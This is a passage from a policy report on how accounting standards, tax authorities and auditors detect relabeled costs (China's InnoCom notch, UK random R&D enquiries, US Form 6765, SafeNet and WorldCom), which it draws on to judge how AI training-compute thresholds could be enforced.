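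In December 2024, FASB staff also asked the public whether to start a project on recording intangible assets, according to an FASB timeline (2025). On May 13, 2026, the board discussed the definition of R&D, the scope of ASC 730 and related disclosures. Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Innovation Accounting Project Tabled for Now by US Board* (2026) reports that the board voted against starting an R&D project for now. Deloitte's *FASB Holds May 13 Meeting* (2026) reports that the board made no decisions and gave its staff suggestions for further research. The two accounts differ about the vote, but in both, the general US rule stays the same for now.

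### Stages, intentions and events

An auditor can usually tell from documents when a company signed a contract, released a product or bought another business. It is much harder to establish when a program became feasible or when managers decided to finish it.

IAS 38 treats research that a company buys differently from research it does itself. When a company acquires another business, it records that business's unfinished research projects as assets if it can identify them separately. It doesn't have to show that the projects will probably succeed, because their estimated value already reflects the chance of failure. The purchase is easy to confirm, though the value is still open to argument.

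The new US software rule uses both kinds of boundary. A commitment to fund a project normally leaves a record, but the probability of completing it is a forecast. Although the FASB has removed project stages that companies could not reliably tell apart, the rule still requires trust in management's judgment.

The line between an experiment and a final training run is similarly hard to check if it depends on what the developer intended. One developer might start a run as a genuine experiment to test a new method, find that the model performs unusually well, and continue training it for release. Another might plan a final run from the beginning but call it an experiment until the results come in. The chips would perform the same operations in both cases.

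The European Commission's guidelines avoid part of this problem, because an experiment's compute counts if its parameters go into the new model, whatever the developer called the run. A regulator with access to training logs and saved copies of the models could check whether the parameters were reused.

This test also applies retroactively, unlike IAS 38, which never lets a company capitalize costs it has already expensed. The developer therefore gains nothing by delaying calling a run final. However, a regulator checking the compute estimate before the main training run would have to rely partly on the developer's plans.

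When a company cannot clearly classify a cost as research or development, IAS 38 treats it as research, which prevents the company from capitalizing the cost to raise its profit. A compute rule should instead count doubtful cases as training, because counting them as research would give the developer the lower training figure it wants.

Developers can also arrange their work to avoid an observable event. Instead of reusing an experimental model's parameters, a developer could use that model as a teacher for the new one, since the European guidelines exempt the compute used to train a teacher. Its records could then show less training compute and still be entirely accurate, because the developer would have changed how it built the model.

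## What happens when a tax threshold depends on the research label?

Some governments lower the tax rate on all of a company's profit once its research spending reaches a set share of its sales. This is the closest legal precedent for a rule that applies once training compute passes a set amount. Economists and tax authorities have measured how much spending companies mislabel as research in response to such tax breaks.

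### A tax cut at 3% of sales

China's InnoCom program lets high-tech companies pay corporate income tax at 15%. To qualify, a company must report research spending above a minimum share of sales. The normal rate for Chinese-owned companies was 33% until a 2008 reform set a common rate of 25%. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used tax records to study how manufacturers responded.

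| Annual sales | Minimum research share before 2008 | Minimum after the reform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 50 million yuan (about $7.75 million) | 5% | 6% |
| 50 to 200 million yuan | 5% | 4% |
| Over 200 million yuan (about $30 million) | 5% | 3% |

Economists call a threshold like this a notch, because the tax bill changes abruptly when a company crosses it. Suppose a company has sales of 1,000 million yuan, taxable profit of 100 million and research spending of 29 million, or 2.9% of sales. It pays 25 million in tax. If it relabels 1 million of travel expenses as research, its profit stays the same but its research share reaches 3%, and its tax falls to 15 million, a saving of ten times the amount it relabeled.

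In practice the company would also need at least 60% of its sales to come from high-tech products, 30% of its staff to have college degrees, and 10% to work in research. It would have to apply for the status and undergo a special audit. Since the reform, it must also have met the criteria for the previous three years.

### Counting companies on either side

Without a tax threshold, one would expect the number of companies to change smoothly as the research share rises. In 2011 there were instead clear spikes: small companies clustered only at 6%, medium ones only at 4% and large ones only at 3%. In 2006 and 2007, when a single threshold applied, the only spike was at 5%. Large foreign-owned companies began to cluster only after they lost the low tax rates they had before the reform. It is hard to explain this pattern without the tax cut.

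To estimate how much the notch raised reported research, Chen and colleagues sorted companies into narrow bins by research share and fitted a curve to the number in each bin:

count(j) = b0 + b1 × d(j) + b2 × d(j)² + … + g(j) × R(j) + error

Here d(j) is the research share in bin j, and R(j) is 1 for bins in a region around the notch and 0 elsewhere. The g terms absorb anything unusual about that region, so companies outside it determine the curve. The curve estimates how many companies each bin would have contained without the program. If it predicts 100 companies just below the notch and 90 just above, but the actual counts are 60 and 130, about 40 companies have moved from below the notch to above it.

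By this method, the notch raised reported research in 2011 by 25% for large companies in the affected region, 17% for medium ones and 10% for small ones. But about half of the large companies that could have moved up stayed below the notch, as did 80% of the small ones, probably because the other conditions were too hard or expensive to meet.

### Where the extra research came from

A spike shows that companies reported more research, but they may also have done more. Chinese accounting rules helped the researchers tell the difference. The rules count research among administrative expenses, along with office salaries and business travel, while the tax records list it separately. If companies reached the notch only by doing more research, their other administrative expenses should not suddenly change at that point.

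Those expenses dropped sharply, by 0.8% of sales for large companies, 1.3% for medium companies and 1.4% for small ones. For large companies, the drop was about a quarter of the research they needed to qualify. There was no drop at the thresholds that applied to other sizes of company, and neither sales nor other kinds of cost jumped at the notch. It is hard to invent an expense because China's tax authority keeps records of the invoices between companies and their business partners, but a false label on a real expense is much harder to catch.

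Some of the drop may have causes other than relabeling. A company that wants the tax cut might check its books more carefully and find research it had failed to count, or it might cut office spending to pay for research. Companies that aim for the notch also differ from those that don't, so the drop does not directly measure the amount relabeled.

To estimate that amount, Chen and colleagues built a model in which a company can stay below the notch or reach it through real research, relabeling or a mixture. Relabeling has an expected cost, which depends on the chance of getting caught and the punishment. For each yuan of reported research, this cost is:

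(e^(ηδ) − 1) / η

where δ is the relabeled share of reported research and η determines how steeply the cost rises. The researchers looked for the values at which simulated companies best matched the real large companies, including the spike, the drop in administrative expenses and differences in productivity. They estimated η at about 6.8. At that value, raising the relabeled share from 10% to 20% roughly triples the expected cost, and raising it to 40% multiplies the cost by about 14. A little relabeling is therefore cheap, while a lot is risky.

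In the model, relabeled expenses made up an average of 24.2% of the research reported by companies that moved up to the notch. The share ranged from 4.3% at the tenth percentile to 42.3% at the ninetieth, and was higher in companies with few good research opportunities. These companies also increased their real research, by a median of 16.4%. The 24.2% depends on assumptions about how companies make decisions, so the visible drop in other expenses is stronger evidence than the exact share.

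Companies relabel more when the reward is larger. In simulations with a 6% threshold, cutting the favorable tax rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabeled share by almost ten percentage points.

The researchers also compared the notch with an ordinary tax credit, which rewards each extra yuan of research. If nobody relabels, the credit costs the government far less for the same increase in real research. If companies relabel 24% under either system, the notch costs less, and the two cost the same when relabeling under the credit is about 14%. Chen and colleagues expect more relabeling under a credit because the tax authority would have to spread its audits over every company that does research, not only those that apply for InnoCom. That is plausible, but they assumed it rather than observed it.

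### Britain checks claims at random

The UK gives tax relief for research without a notch like China's. For years its tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), underestimated how much of this relief went to companies that weren't entitled to it. According to TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023), HMRC first put the loss for 2020-21 at £338 million, then raised it to £1.13 billion. In the scheme for small and medium-sized companies, the estimated rate of error and fraud rose from 5.5% to 24.4%.

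The new figures came from a random enquiry program, in which HMRC inspects in detail every claim in a representative sample from small and medium-sized companies. Its ordinary checks concentrate on risky claims, so they can recover money but are a poor guide to the average claim. In 2023-24, 77% of those ordinary checks led to a correction, according to HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024). In the random sample for 2021-22, about half of the claims were wrong.

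In that sample, 30% of the claims involved no qualifying research. Another 21% included some real research, but the companies claimed too much relief, which is closer to classification shifting. HMRC found signs of fraud in fewer than 10% of cases, so most of the errors may have been careless or honest.

Error rates varied widely. By value, 12% of claims based on more than £1 million of spending were wrong, compared with 43% of those based on £100,000 to £250,000. The rate was 15% in manufacturing and 91% in accommodation and catering. It was 64% for first-time claimants and 21% for companies that had claimed before. HMRC gives the illustrative example of a restaurant whose adviser persuades it to claim for recipe development and takes £1,600 of the £4,000 relief as a fee.

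Nobody knows how much the government lost before the random checks began. Tax Policy Associates' *The UK has lost up to £10bn* (2024) assumes there was no error or fraud in 2013-14 and that the rate then rose steadily until 2020-21. This is a guess, but it gives an idea of how much the lack of measurement may have cost.

### The information form and the falling error rate

Since August 2023, companies have had to send an additional information form with every claim. The form asks for a breakdown of projects and costs, as the accountancy firm Dunkleys explains. HMRC uses the answers to decide which claims to investigate. Before the form was required, about half of claimants sent no supporting information.

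Estimated error and fraud has fallen a long way. The table shows HMRC's successive estimates of the overall rate for each year. Some of the later revisions come from Cooper Parry's *HMRC Annual Report 2024-25* and Azets' *HMRC Annual Report 2025-26*.

| Year of relief | Estimate published in 2024 | Published in 2025 | Published in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020-21 | 16.7% | | |
| 2021-22 | 17.6% | | |
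| 2022-23 | 13.3% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 2023-24 | 7.8% | 6.5% | 6.4% |
| 2024-25 | | 5.9% | 5.3% |
| 2025-26 | | | 5.3% |

The latest rate amounts to £475 million, according to HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). It partly reflects assumptions about recent changes, and HMRC won't know the full effect of those changes until it has finished a sample of enquiries into 2025-26 returns. The error is still large enough for the government's auditor to qualify its opinion on HMRC's accounts, as the National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26 Accounts* shows.

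It would be tempting to credit the form, but a great deal else changed at around the same time:

- HMRC increased its staff for checking research claims from about 100 in 2020-21 to more than 500, and raised the share of claims it checked from 10% to 17% in a single year.
- Companies had to file claims digitally and name both a responsible officer and any advisers. Some also had to notify HMRC in advance.
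- HMRC stopped most payments of relief into advisers' bank accounts. More than 90% of claims that were fraudulent or showed signs of fraud had used such accounts.
- The government capped some small companies' claims, changed the rates of relief and merged the main schemes.

HMRC also wrote to about 7,500 companies in the care home sector, where research is rare. These measures may have worked together, since the form would be of little use without staff to read it.

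The timing is also inconclusive. The estimate had already fallen to 9.9% for 2022-23, a year that ended before the form became compulsory. But companies claim after doing the work, so some claims for that year may have included the form.

The number of claims fell from 83,240 for 2021-22 to 65,690 for 2022-23. Their value fell most for claims with less than £20,000 of spending and in sectors such as hospitality, which suggests that many bad claims disappeared. Some honest companies may have stopped claiming too. An ordinary check took 246 days on average in 2023-24, and complaints doubled to 423. In May 2026 HMRC began a pilot that lets smaller companies ask in advance whether a project counts as research, according to Bloomberg Tax's *HMRC Launches Advance Assurance Service for R&D Tax Claims* (2026).

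The British figures are good evidence that random checks can expose a problem an authority has badly underestimated, but much weaker evidence that any one measure, including the form, reduced it.

### America starts from the audited accounts

The US research credit is generally a percentage of qualifying research costs above a base amount. Working out which costs qualify takes a lot of effort, so the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lets large companies start from the research expense in their audited accounts. The IRS sets out this option in *Guidance for Allowance of the Credit for Increasing Research Activities* (2020), known as the ASC 730 directive.

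A company can use the directive if it has at least $10 million in assets and its audited US accounts show research expense separately. It adjusts that expense as the directive specifies, for instance by removing research done abroad, which the credit doesn't cover. If the company meets all the requirements, IRS examiners accept the result as sufficient evidence of its qualifying costs. They can still examine any amount it claims beyond that.

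The company must reconcile the adjusted figure with its tax claim, and an authorized person must certify the calculation under penalty of perjury. The company must also keep records that let an examiner trace the total to individual ledger accounts and cost centers. If it says its research expense includes no other costs, it must explain how it checked.

This makes it harder to give investors one research figure and the tax authority another, but it offers less protection when both figures are wrong in the same direction. A company that moves production costs into research can raise both its gross margin and its tax credit with a single entry. The IRS would then depend on the auditor to notice, and McVay argues that auditors may put less effort into errors that leave profit unchanged. The IRS's *FAQs* also state that the directive doesn't decide whether the underlying work is qualified research.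 The directive is mainly meant to save effort, and it provides no before-and-after error rates like Britain's.

### Research costs, project by project

The IRS now also asks for more detail about individual projects. Its *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025) require most companies claiming the credit to complete Section G for tax years beginning after 2025. These companies divide their research costs among "business components", such as a product, a process or a piece of software. They list the largest components first until they have covered 80% of those costs or reached 50 components, and combine the rest. Some small businesses are exempt.

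For each component, the company separates the wages of people who did the research from those of their supervisors and support staff. It also reports its spending on supplies, outside contractors and rented computers. The name or code of each component should match the company's own records, so an examiner can look up the work each figure covers.

Another rule deals with relabeling over time. If a company adds a new category of research cost or reclassifies an old one, it must adjust its base year in the same way. As a simplified example, suppose a company had 100 of research costs in its base year and has the same costs now, but has started counting 10 of product testing as research. Its research appears to have increased to 110. If it also spent 10 on testing in the base year, the adjusted base is 110 too, and the apparent increase disappears.

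Companies that use the ASC 730 directive can enter the whole amount as a single item in Section G. If this covers at least 80% of their research costs, they don't have to list any other components. The audited total therefore replaces the project detail, which leaves the IRS with less information for spotting a mislabeled project. Companies with a calendar tax year will generally file their first required Section G in 2027, so there are no results yet.

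### Claiming too much and reporting too little

Taxpayers gain by claiming research they didn't do, but an AI developer near a compute threshold would gain by omitting some of its training, which is harder to find. A company that wants tax relief has to file a claim that includes the doubtful amount, and the tax authority can ask for proof and refuse to pay if none arrives. A developer whose estimate is below the European threshold doesn't have to notify anyone, and the omitted operations would be in its records for inference or experiments.

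A compute version of Section G would therefore need project-level detail about the work that a developer *excluded* from its training count. Random checks would also have to include developers that had reported nothing. The base-year rule would be easier to adapt, because a regulator could require a developer that changes its categories to recalculate the compute of its earlier models.

The bunching method would be harder to use here. Relabeling would produce a cluster of models just below the threshold instead of just above it, but so would real reductions in training compute. The Chinese study covered about 300,000 companies a year, far more than the number of models near 10^25 FLOP. It could also look for relabeling in the expense category the costs were moved from. A regulator would need data on the categories that training compute might have been moved to.

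US tax forms could sometimes provide an independent clue that compute has been relabeled. If a developer records a batch of work as customer inference in its compute ledger but claims the chip rental as research, the two records conflict. But a company can claim rented computers on Form 6765 only if they are off its premises and it is not their operator or primary user. This probably rules out many of the large clusters that developers reserve for themselves, and all the chips they own.

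## Which audit and control procedures reduced misclassification?

Tax inspectors have a reason to check tax claims for research spending, because a false one costs the government money. Auditors have less reason to question a misclassified expense, since the company's profit is correct either way. They have procedures that can find such errors, but researchers have mostly compared types of auditors and boards instead of individual procedures, so the evidence about what works is indirect.

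### An error that leaves profit unchanged

Auditors concentrate on material errors, meaning those large or important enough to influence a reader's decisions. A common rule of thumb treats an error below 5% as immaterial. For the simple company with a profit of 10, that threshold is 0.5. The 3 that the manager moved into special items is six times the threshold and 20% of core earnings, but an auditor who looked only at profit would see no error because the move did not change profit.

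Audits also tend to concentrate on the balance sheet, as Abernathy and colleagues point out. Moving an expense from one line of the income statement to another doesn't change the company's assets or debts.

The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which is staff guidance rather than a formal rule, accepts 5% as a starting point for judging whether an error is material but rejects relying on any percentage alone. A small error may be material if it hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, raises managers' pay, or helps the company comply with a loan covenant or regulatory requirement. These are also the usual motives for classification shifting.

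The bulletin also covers errors that cancel each other out. If a company overstates its revenue by a material amount and its expenses by the same amount, its accounts are misleading even though profit is right. Auditors should add up the errors that affect each subtotal, and consider where in the accounts an error appears as well as its size.

Shifting an expense to the wrong category is risky for a manager even when the amount is small. The SEC's staff argue that a manager who misstates a figure on purpose presumably expects investors to care about it, which is evidence that the misstatement is material. Even an immaterial misstatement may break the law that requires companies to keep reasonably detailed and accurate books. If an auditor finds such a violation, the company's audit committee (the board members who oversee its accounts and auditors) generally must be told.

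The staff are more lenient where reasonable people could disagree about the right treatment. This makes sense for honest mistakes, but it also helps a manager who shifts ambiguous costs, such as the fees of lawyers who worked on both a merger and everyday business.

Under International Standard on Auditing 450, auditors should consider how a classification error affects loan covenants, subtotals and important ratios. They may judge the error immaterial even when it exceeds the amount they would normally accept. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the auditor knows which subtotal matters to readers.

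Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) reports that experts who discussed the SEC bulletin on its 25th anniversary thought it had held up well, though auditors and companies might need better training in applying it. The experts included Lynn Turner, the bulletin's architect, so their verdict is not independent.

### Looking for the missing 3

An auditor who suspects that some of the simple company's 8 in special items are ordinary expenses can take a sample of the entries and trace each one to the invoice, contract or payroll record behind it. An invoice for merger advice supports the label, while one for routine employment advice doesn't. The sample has to come from special items, because a sample of administrative expenses would miss any costs that had been moved out.

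The chance that a random sample catches the shift depends on how the manager moved the 3. If special items consist of 80 entries of 0.1 each and 30 of them are misclassified, a random sample of ten will include at least one of those 30 more than 99% of the time. If the manager instead made a single entry of 3 alongside 50 genuine entries of 0.1, a random sample of ten would miss it 80% of the time.

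Auditors therefore pick out large entries too. They also test manual journal entries, which people make by hand, unlike those the accounting system generates from an invoice or a payroll run. US and international auditing standards require tests of journal entries because senior managers can override a company's normal controls. The auditor first checks that the list of entries is complete, then looks for unusual ones, such as entries for round amounts, entries without an explanation, or entries that senior staff made after the period ended. For each one, the auditor asks who approved it and what evidence supports it.

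The search also has to cover last-minute adjustments that never reach the ledger, since managers can shift expenses outside the accounting system.

To check shared costs, an auditor can ask for the company's written policy on dividing them, recalculate the division and compare it with earlier years. If the policy is to split the lawyers' fees by the hours they spent on the merger, their timesheets should support the split. A company that assigned half of the fees to the merger last year and 80% this year, after most of the merger work had ended, would need to explain the increase. The auditor also has to judge whether the policy makes sense, because a company can apply a bad policy consistently.

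Finally, the auditor can predict what each line should show. If the simple company's administrative expenses were 24 last year and its payroll records suggest a small increase, the auditor might expect 25. The reported 22 is 12% lower. The auditor would ask about this gap if the threshold set in advance was 10%, but not if it was 15%.

This resembles McVay's test, but the auditor can use payroll records, contracts and budgets that outsiders never see. The prediction can also help the auditor notice that an expense is missing from its usual line, which tracing a few invoices might not do. The prediction can't show where the expense went, so the auditor still has to look for a matching excess elsewhere.

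### Do large auditors make a difference?

Researchers usually can't see which procedures an auditor used, so they often compare clients of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) with clients of smaller firms. The Big Four have more to lose from a scandal and may do more thorough work.

The results differ between countries. Haw, Ho and Li (2011) found that misclassification of expenses was common and economically significant in East Asia, and later researchers cite the study as evidence that auditors can help curb it. *Do Big 4 auditors limit classification shifting?* (Nagar, Desai and Jacob, 2022) found significantly less shifting among Big Four clients in India. The Big Four's higher fees were also associated with less shifting, which might mean companies were paying for more thorough audits.

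In *Factors Affecting the Choice of Core Earnings Management Tool*, Bansal (2024) studied a large sample of Indian companies from 2000 to 2019 and concluded that Big Four auditors constrain expense shifting but not revenue shifting. In revenue shifting, a company records income such as rent or dividends as revenue from its main business, which raises both its sales and its core earnings.

The statistics give little support for the first half of this conclusion. In 31,960 company-years, unexpected core earnings rose with nonoperating expenses (coefficient 0.061, t = 1.98), as one would expect if some companies were shifting. Another term measured how much this link differed for Big Four clients, and it should be clearly negative if the Big Four reduced shifting. It was positive and statistically insignificant (0.116, t = 1.23), so the test showed no clear difference between Big Four clients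 and other companies. Bansal treated the lack of significance as evidence that the Big Four constrained shifting.

The revenue results, from 35,480 company-years, fit the second half of the conclusion better. When a company relabels other income as operating revenue, other income should fall as operating revenue rises, so a negative link between them suggests shifting. Among large companies, the link was more negative by 0.070 for Big Four clients than for other auditors' clients (t = −2.11). The Big Four don't appear to have prevented revenue shifting by their large clients, which may even have done more of it than other large companies.

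The study has other weaknesses. The Big Four or their affiliates audited only 12.3% of the company-years. Bansal matched similar companies to make the comparison fairer, but paired large and old companies with small and young ones, not Big Four clients with other auditors' clients. The main results also became much weaker when Bansal controlled for each company's permanent characteristics.

Zhang's doctoral dissertation, *Auditors' Reactions to and Companies' Control of Classification Shifting* (2010), examined quarterly US accounts from 1988 to 2007. It found that auditors who specialized in a client's industry curbed shifting before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on auditing and internal controls. Big Four offices also seemed to restrain it in economically important clients during that period. After the act, the Big Four, industry specialists and long-serving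 auditors tended to allow shifting by clients that brought large revenues to the local office.

Zhang's explanation is that companies turned to other kinds of earnings management once accrual manipulation became harder. This could explain why managers were more inclined to shift expenses, but it could not by itself explain why auditors were more tolerant of their largest clients. Zhang also found no relationship between material weaknesses in internal controls and shifting, possibly because controls are designed to stop employees from making unauthorized entries, while senior managers may order the shifting.

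### Better auditors or better clients?

A company that intends to report honestly may be more willing to hire a strict auditor, and a strict auditor may turn down risky clients. Either could lead to less shifting among Big Four clients even if the audits made no difference. Statistical controls for size, debt and growth help only if they capture how honest companies differ from others.

One way around this problem is to study companies that didn't choose their auditor. South Korean regulators have assigned auditors to some companies, and *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* found no sign that those auditors did better work. The measures included unusual accruals, hours worked, critical audit opinions and how often clients met earnings benchmarks, but not classification. The regulators also chose the companies selectively. If they picked more troubled ones, the assigned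 auditors may have helped without producing better results than other auditors.

Experiments offer another solution, because the researchers decide which case each auditor sees. Desai and Nagar (2016), in *Are auditors unable to detect classification shifting or merely not willing*, ran two experiments to find out why auditors failed to curb shifting in countries with weak legal institutions. The auditors considered misclassification when assessing fraud risk and deciding how much work to do. But they were less willing to report it where they faced little risk of a lawsuit, and more willing to qualify their opinion if the company was also listed in a country with stronger institutions.

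This is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of Big Four clients with other companies, though auditors may behave differently when a real client could dismiss them. It suggests that better detection methods would achieve little where auditors have no reason to report what they find.

### Boards and audit committees

An audit committee can question managers and back an auditor who disagrees with them, though it doesn't trace invoices itself. Zalata and Roberts (2016), in *Internal Corporate Governance and Classification Shifting Practices*, examined 713 company-years from the UK, where accounting standards gave companies considerable freedom to label costs as nonrecurring. Companies whose boards and audit committees scored higher on overall quality showed less shifting. Directors' independence and long service seemed to help, while directors who owned shares or were chief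 executives seemed to weaken monitoring.

Usman, Nwachukwu and colleagues (2023) compared the UK with Germany in *Audit Quality and Classification Shifting*, using 2,110 company-years from 2010 to 2019. Despite the title, they measured the characteristics of audit committees, not the work of auditors.

| Audit committee characteristic | UK | Germany |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women on the committee | Less shifting | Less shifting |
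| Financial expertise | Less shifting | Less shifting |
| More frequent meetings | Less shifting | No clear link |
| More members | No clear link | More shifting |

Usman and colleagues attribute the differences to the two countries' institutions. For example, German law limited an auditor's liability for negligence toward a listed client to €4 million and gave outsiders little scope to sue. That would fit the experiments on legal liability, but comparing two countries can't separate the effect of one legal difference from the effects of many others.

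The German results also conflict with an earlier study by some of the same researchers. That study covered German companies over the same period, 2010 to 2019, but linked larger committees and more frequent meetings to less shifting. Since such similar studies disagree, a company can't rely on adding members or meetings to reduce misclassification.

Financial expertise on audit committees has more consistent support. Usman and colleagues report that Zalata and Roberts, using data from 2008 to 2010, also found less shifting where committees had more of it. Good governance may matter for other kinds of classification too. *Does the board of directors and (non)-executives' ownership mitigate interest payment classification* (Hessian, Zalata and Hussainey, 2024) found that well-governed UK companies were less likely to move interest payments to a different part of the cash flow statement. But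 none of these studies assigned directors to companies at random, and companies that value honest accounts may appoint better directors.

### When other methods become harder

Stricter checks on one kind of earnings management may lead managers to use another. Abernathy and colleagues tested whether companies shift expenses more when accrual manipulation and real earnings management are difficult or costly. Their data covered 33,619 US company-years from 1988 to 2011, excluding financial companies and utilities.

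They first predicted core earnings with a version of McVay's equation that used only working capital accruals, such as changes in inventory and unpaid bills. They classed a company as shifting in a given year if its core earnings were higher than predicted and its earnings per share were higher in an analysts' database than in its official accounts. A higher figure in the database usually means analysts left out some costs as unusual. This method classed 21% of company-years as shifting.

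Abernathy and colleagues then used logistic regression to estimate how each condition changed the odds that a company was labeled as shifting. The last column of the table converts their coefficients into probabilities for a company that would otherwise have the average 21% chance of that label.

| Condition | Coefficient | Resulting chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Institutions own 78% of the shares instead of 28% | 0.422 per unit of ownership | 24.7% |
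| High net operating assets for the industry | 0.190 | 24.3% |
| Analysts forecast the company's cash flow | 0.177 | 24.1% |
| Financial health score of 2.3 instead of 6.3 | −0.010 per point | 21.7% |
| Market share of 0.1% instead of 5.1% | −0.597 per unit of share | 21.5% |
| Same auditor for more than eight years | −0.068 | 19.9% |

Institutional investors, weak finances and a small market share make real earnings management harder or more damaging. An investor may object to canceling useful research, for example, and a struggling company may not survive the damage. High net operating assets suggest that a company has already used much of its room to manipulate accruals, because profits it recorded too early remain on the balance sheet. A cash flow forecast makes accruals easier to check, since readers can compare it with the earnings forecast.

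All of these conditions were associated with modestly more shifting. A higher tax rate, which makes real earnings management more expensive, had no significant effect. The length of a company's operating cycle, another measure of its room to manipulate accruals, also had no significant effect.

The results for auditors and regulation are less clear. Shifting did not differ significantly between companies with and without a large international auditor (z = 1.19), or before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Auditors may still have stopped some shifting directly while also making accrual manipulation harder, which would push other managers toward shifting. Long-serving auditors were associated with slightly less shifting (z = −2.05), perhaps because they knew the client's costs better.

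Abernathy and colleagues repeated the test on 7,638 company-years in which a company had barely met an earnings benchmark, and so had more reason to manipulate its accounts. The results for institutional ownership, financial health, market share, net operating assets and cash flow forecasts held up. Auditor tenure was no longer significantly associated with shifting, and a longer operating cycle was now associated with more shifting, the opposite of what they had predicted.

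Abernathy and colleagues also compared the three methods. In the full sample, shifting was less likely in companies with unexpectedly high real earnings management (−0.266, z = −4.63) or accrual manipulation (−1.751, z = −8.32). An increase of one standard deviation lowered the odds of shifting by about 7% for real earnings management and 11% for accrual manipulation. They concluded that managers use shifting as a substitute for the other two.

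However, part of the link with accruals may be arithmetic, much like the accruals problem in McVay's test. An honest write-off lowers a company's accruals. Analysts also leave the loss out of their earnings figure, so the company meets half of the test for shifting. The same arithmetic can't easily explain the results for real earnings management.

The method can also wrongly flag a successful restructuring as shifting. Large shareholders might push for restructuring, which could partly explain the higher rate of apparent shifting where institutions own more shares.

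Even so, the study is a good reason to check the other lines in the accounts whenever a rule or audit makes one kind of manipulation harder. A fall in suspicious accruals would be less encouraging if special items rose at the same time.

### Integration costs at SafeNet

In 2000, the SEC said that classifying amounts properly in the income statement was as important as measuring them properly. It later brought cases against several companies for misclassification, including Dell, Symbol Technologies and the cybersecurity company SafeNet.

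Like many companies that buy others, SafeNet reported a non-GAAP profit that excluded the cost of integrating its acquisitions. The SEC alleged that two executives, Caputo and Mueller, knew that normal business would not be enough to meet the company's earnings targets, and that Mueller had accounting staff improperly move ordinary expenses into integration costs. These expenses included marketing and the cost of complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, according to Willkie's *SEC Brings First Regulation G Enforcement Action* (2009). Cooley's *SEC brings first Reg G case* adds that they included all of the company's advertising.

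SafeNet's scheme ran from the third quarter of 2004 to the second quarter of 2005. According to vLex's *Mind The (Non-)GAAP*, the company also adopted three new categories of "nonrecurring" expense in the scheme's last quarter. An auditor comparing the company's policy with the previous quarter's could have asked why it needed them. Tracing entries to invoices should also have raised questions, since it is hard to see how a company's entire advertising budget could be a cost of combining businesses.

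The SEC made SafeNet's misclassification public in a complaint that also covered backdated stock options. SafeNet agreed to pay a $1 million fine in 2009 (Brush, 2009, *SafeNet Settles SEC 'Non-GAAP' Suit For $1M*). The case was the SEC's first under Regulation G, which bars companies from misleading investors with non-GAAP figures.

According to the SEC, SafeNet also improperly reduced its accruals and reserves, which raised its official profit. On average, companies may use shifting instead of accrual manipulation, but SafeNet's managers apparently used both at once.

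### DXC's missing policy and WorldCom's missing invoices

DXC Technology, an IT company, had a similar category for transaction, separation and integration costs, which it excluded from its non-GAAP profit. In March 2023, the SEC found that DXC had misclassified tens of millions of dollars of other expenses as these costs between 2018 and early 2020. The SEC described DXC's conduct as negligent, whereas it had accused SafeNet's managers of deliberate manipulation.

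The SEC found that DXC had no adequate policy or controls for deciding which costs belonged in the category. Without a written definition, employees had no consistent basis for rejecting a doubtful cost, and reviewers had little to check their decisions against. Without admitting or denying the findings, DXC paid an $8 million penalty and agreed to introduce a policy and controls.

WorldCom's fraud was much larger. The company paid other telecommunications companies to carry its customers' calls and data, and it recorded some of these "line costs" as assets. This was not strictly classification shifting, because it changed the timing of profit, but the false entries similarly moved real costs to the wrong accounts.

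WorldCom's internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, found the entries in 2002. They noticed large transfers into asset accounts, asked for supporting evidence and learned there was none. In June the company announced that it had improperly capitalized about $3.8 billion. It filed for bankruptcy the next month, and several executives, including the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, later went to prison.

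The external auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the 2001 accounts. Cooper's team had access to the ledger and kept asking for evidence to support the entries. It had no special statistical method. Cooper normally reported to the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, who had ordered the transfers, so the team took its findings to the board's audit committee instead.

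## Which disclosure rules reduced misclassification, and which moved it to another line?

Cynthia Cooper's team could inspect WorldCom's ledger, but investors and lenders see only what a company publishes. Regulators have therefore required companies to disclose more about how they calculate adjusted profit, how much they spend on research and which kinds of cost make up each line of their accounts. Researchers have measured the effects of two such changes, one in the US and one in China, and companies seem to have responded to both partly by relabeling costs. Two broader rules, one international and one American, apply to accounting years that begin in 2027, so there are no results for them yet.

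### What a reconciliation can show

US public companies that announce a non-GAAP measure have had to follow Regulation G since March 28, 2003. The SEC's *Conditions for Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures* explains that they must also publish the closest GAAP figure and a reconciliation that lists the differences between the two. They must not present the measure in a misleading way.

Suppose the simple company, with its official profit of 10, wants to announce an adjusted profit of 18. Leaving out its special items of 5 raises the figure only to 15. Before Regulation G, the company could also leave out 3 of administrative expenses in its press release without listing them. Now it has to list them, unless it has moved them into special items.

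| | Excludes the expenses openly | Moves them into special items first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official profit | 10 | 10 |
| Add back special items | 5 | 8 |
| Add back administrative expenses | 3 | 0 |
| **Adjusted profit** | **18** | **18** |

Anyone who read the first reconciliation would ask why it excludes ordinary office costs, while the second looks like that of any company that has restructured. The rule should therefore discourage companies from openly excluding ordinary expenses, but it may also give them a reason to relabel those expenses.

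### Fewer recurring exclusions, worse special items

*SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting* (Kolev, Marquardt and McVay, 2008) looked for both effects in 104,954 company-quarters between 1998 and 2004. It compared official profit with the figure in an analysts' database, which is usually close to the adjusted profit the company announces. It then split the difference into special items and other exclusions, such as research costs or the gradual write-down of goodwill.

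If an excluded cost really is a one-off, it shouldn't predict the next year's expenses. If it recurs in full every quarter, each dollar excluded should be followed by four dollars of expenses over the next four quarters. Kolev and colleagues estimated this relationship with a regression that also controlled for adjusted profit, growth, size, losses and several other influences.

| Each dollar of | Operating income over the next year, before mid-2001 | After mid-2001 |
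| --- | --- | --- |
| All exclusions | −$0.55 | −$0.24 |
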